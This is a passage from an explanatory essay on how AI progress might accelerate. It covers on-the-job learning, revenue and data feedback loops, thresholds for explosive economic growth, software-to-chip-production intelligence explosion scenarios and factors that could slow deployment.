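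Pooling experience across copies could make a large difference. If 10,000 copies worked as bookkeepers for a year, the combined system would gain 10,000 years of experience. Much of it would be repetitive, but a kind of fraud that a bookkeeper meets once in a 40-year career would turn up about 250 times.

Patel doesn't explain how developers would combine lessons from thousands of different jobs in one model, and some customers would refuse to let them try. It is also unclear how far such a system would surpass people. Corrections from colleagues might bring it up to the level of the best workers in each field, but to go further it would have to make its own discoveries. Its abilities could grow quickly across many fields and then stop once it had learned most jobs, unless it also became better at improving AI or earned enough to pay for much more computing power.

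Patel distinguishes his proposal from simply collecting more data. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on each task was easy enough to collect. Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. More data might teach an AI the separate tasks in a job, but the AI still wouldn't come to understand a particular employer.

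### How close AI is to learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He also gave even odds that by 2028 it could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He didn't expect learning on the job to arrive all at once, because companies have an incentive to release early versions that only partly work.

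In a reply collected in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to automate AI research first and the automated researchers to find a better learning method soon afterwards, so wide deployment would come after a takeoff in research ability. He also thought developers could approach on-the-job learning gradually by training a model on new workplace data every week and eventually every day.

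Greenblatt thought the gap between people and AI was one of degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can do much the same. AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each attempt, but it has been improving at both. He added that AI fails at many useful tasks for other reasons. At the time, for example, agents working alone on software couldn't match what a person achieved in three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to explain much of the difference.

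Zvi thought Patel could solve many of his problems with better examples, notes and tools. He pointed out that employers may spend years training a person before the work pays for itself, and few have made a comparable effort to teach an AI one job.

Products have so far relied mostly on notes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarised long sessions to free up memory, and Patel found that it sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Context management has since become much more effective, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but what one copy learns from its games does not carry over to other copies. Patel's later essay still treats learning on the job as a future breakthrough.

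### How revenue could strengthen the loop

Deployment could also speed up AI progress in ways other than learning at work. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic loop in which better AI produces more revenue, which pays for the compute and data that improve the AI further. The loop can describe a whole economy or a single AI company, and it is already operating in AI companies.

Their condition for acceleration is that the contributions of three channels add up to more than 1. The first channel is the research loop. In the second, revenue pays for training compute and data, which improve AI directly. In the third, revenue pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

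An invented example shows how the channels combine. Suppose the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is 0.5. Other channels must then supply another 0.5 to keep progress from slowing. Suppose also that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI's ability by 1 per cent, which makes algorithms improve 0.3 per cent faster. The research loop then supplies 0.3, or 60 per cent of the missing 0.5.

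Now suppose a 1 per cent rise in ability also raises revenue by 0.2 per cent. Ability rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra training compute and by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra data. A 1 per cent increase in compute for both experiments and AI researchers makes algorithms improve 0.5 per cent faster.

| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop | 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 |
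| Revenue pays for training compute and data | 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Revenue pays for experiments and AI researchers | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

The research loop would die out by itself. The three channels together make progress accelerate, but their total is only slightly above the level needed. If revenue could buy no extra data, the total would fall to 1.0, and progress would continue at a steady percentage rate. If slow adoption halved the effect of ability on revenue, the total would be 0.85, and that rate would decline over time.

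The economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for further improvements to it, could accelerate even without better algorithms. In this example, that would happen if a 1 per cent rise in ability raised revenue by more than about 0.67 per cent, since 0.67 × 1.5 is about 1.

The condition assumes that a 1 per cent rise in revenue makes a company add compute and data 1 per cent faster. This is reasonable for compute while chips are available at a steady price, but much less certain for data, because some data isn't for sale at any price an AI company would pay. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, and they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

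Companies can collect some of their data from their own operations instead of buying it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Farboodi, Koh and Xia, who argue in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) that economic growth driven by AI generates more data, which improves AI and produces further growth. For instance, an AI that handles insurance claims creates a record of each claim and eventually of which decisions customers challenged. Employees generate data too. Reuters reported in 2026 that Meta was about to start capturing its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

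Data from use tends to accumulate where AI already works well enough to be used. A system that handles a million insurance claims gets better at handling claims, but it gets no data from surgery if no hospital lets it operate. More use therefore adds data in familiar fields more easily than in new ones. People may have to produce the first records in each new field before the loop can start there.

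### How much automation an explosion would need

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In the model, research in one industry can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these feedback loops is stronger than the slowdown that occurs as new ideas become harder to find. Whether this happens depends on how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how quickly ideas become harder to find in each field, and what share of tasks AI can do.

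They explain the condition more simply in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, which the economy can then spend on more AI. With their estimates, this happens once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every part of the economy, while at 8 per cent long-run growth only doubles.

The threshold is lower if AI is especially good at research. In one simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years. In this model, a takeoff requires AI to have some ability outside AI research, but far less than it would need to do most jobs.

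These percentages are low partly because the basic model assumes that more of one kind of work can always make up for less of another. If AI's tasks have a weight of 0.1 in the model and AI does a thousand times as much of that work as before, total output doubles, even if people do no more of anything else. In a hospital, a thousand times as much paperwork would not double the number of operations. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, output would not rise at all until people did more of the remaining work.

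Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough that few tasks hold up the rest for long. This would depend on general ability, because AI would have to keep learning new kinds of work throughout the takeoff. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth, so an explosion in their sense need not be a rapid takeoff.

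### From software to chips and factories

Automating work outside AI companies could also increase the supply of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between explosions driven by better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI could improve chip technology by doing the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. To increase production, AI and robots would also have to mine materials and build and run chip factories.

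| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Chance when earlier loops also run | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold, with energy captured on Earth |

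Forethought calls these numbers very rough and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns are better. In the past, each doubling of effort in hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. For production, twice as many robots could build about twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would raise output further.

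The slower loops also require much broader ability. AI companies can record their own software work, but chip developers work elsewhere. They pass much of their knowledge from one specialist to the next and have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production needs robots that can do many kinds of manual work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI progress. If software alone can't sustain a takeoff, general ability and data from outside AI companies become far more important.

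Such a takeoff might not feel rapid for a long time. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough without new factories, which take years to build, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In another scenario, a software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and slower growth through chips and factories follows. A larger software explosion might shorten chipmaking delays so much that people would hardly notice the shift from one feedback loop to the next.

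### Broad automation or automated research

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. They also describe GATE, a model of AI automation. In the model, growth surges more easily than they had expected, and this justifies much larger investment in AI.

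Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who helped develop GATE and later co-founded Mechanize, think broad automation matters more than automated research. They argue that formal research accounts for only part of past productivity growth, so automating research alone would miss much of AI's economic value. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would also have to use computers well, recover from mistakes and manage long projects. The same skills would let it do many other jobs, so broad automation would not require a research explosion first.

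Their company, Mechanize, also emphasises the need for new data. An essay it published, which Patel quotes, compares training agents today with trying to train GPT-4 on only the text that existed in digital form in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it would benefit if AI companies agreed, but the comparison is reasonable for work that nobody has recorded.

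One reply is that research's past contribution is a poor guide to what an AI workforce could contribute, since that workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years. AI research also improves the AI workers in every other field, whereas most research doesn't improve human workers. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production.

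Events in 2026 favour this reply, because AI has sped up work inside at least one AI company well before most other businesses have noticed a large effect. But the models used for that work had very broad training, which supports Erdil and Barnett's point about shared skills. They could be right that most of the economic value will come from broad automation, even if AI research speeds up first.

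### What could slow wide deployment

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. They may underestimate AI's future effect, but their expectations affect how quickly they reorganise work around it.

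AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, by about threefold a year, so the loop is stronger for them than for the economy. Their revenue can't keep growing at that rate for long unless the economy also grows much faster. A company that started with $50 billion in annual revenue and tripled it every year would take in $109 trillion after seven years, roughly the output of the whole world today.

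For now, investors fund most of the companies' spending. This lets the loop run faster than customer revenue alone would allow, because companies can buy chips in expectation of future revenue. It also makes the loop fragile, because spending could fall if investors lost confidence, even while the models were still improving.

Physical supply is another limit. Patel doubts that training compute can keep growing at its recent rate beyond this decade, because chips, power or the share of world output available for it will run short. Local opposition is already making expansion harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years.

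A shortage of chips would slow the training of better models and limit how many copies could work and learn at once. Each copy in an ordinary job uses computing power that an AI company could have used for research. A company that expected a research explosion might therefore keep its chips for its own researchers and put off wide deployment.

Firms may also refuse to share their data, although Davidson expects competition to push most of them to share it. Regulation could limit both revenue and learning. If a government barred AI from treating patients, for example, AI companies would lose the income from that work and the experience their systems needed to improve at it. A research loop inside a data centre would not need government permission, at least until the company needed more power or chips.
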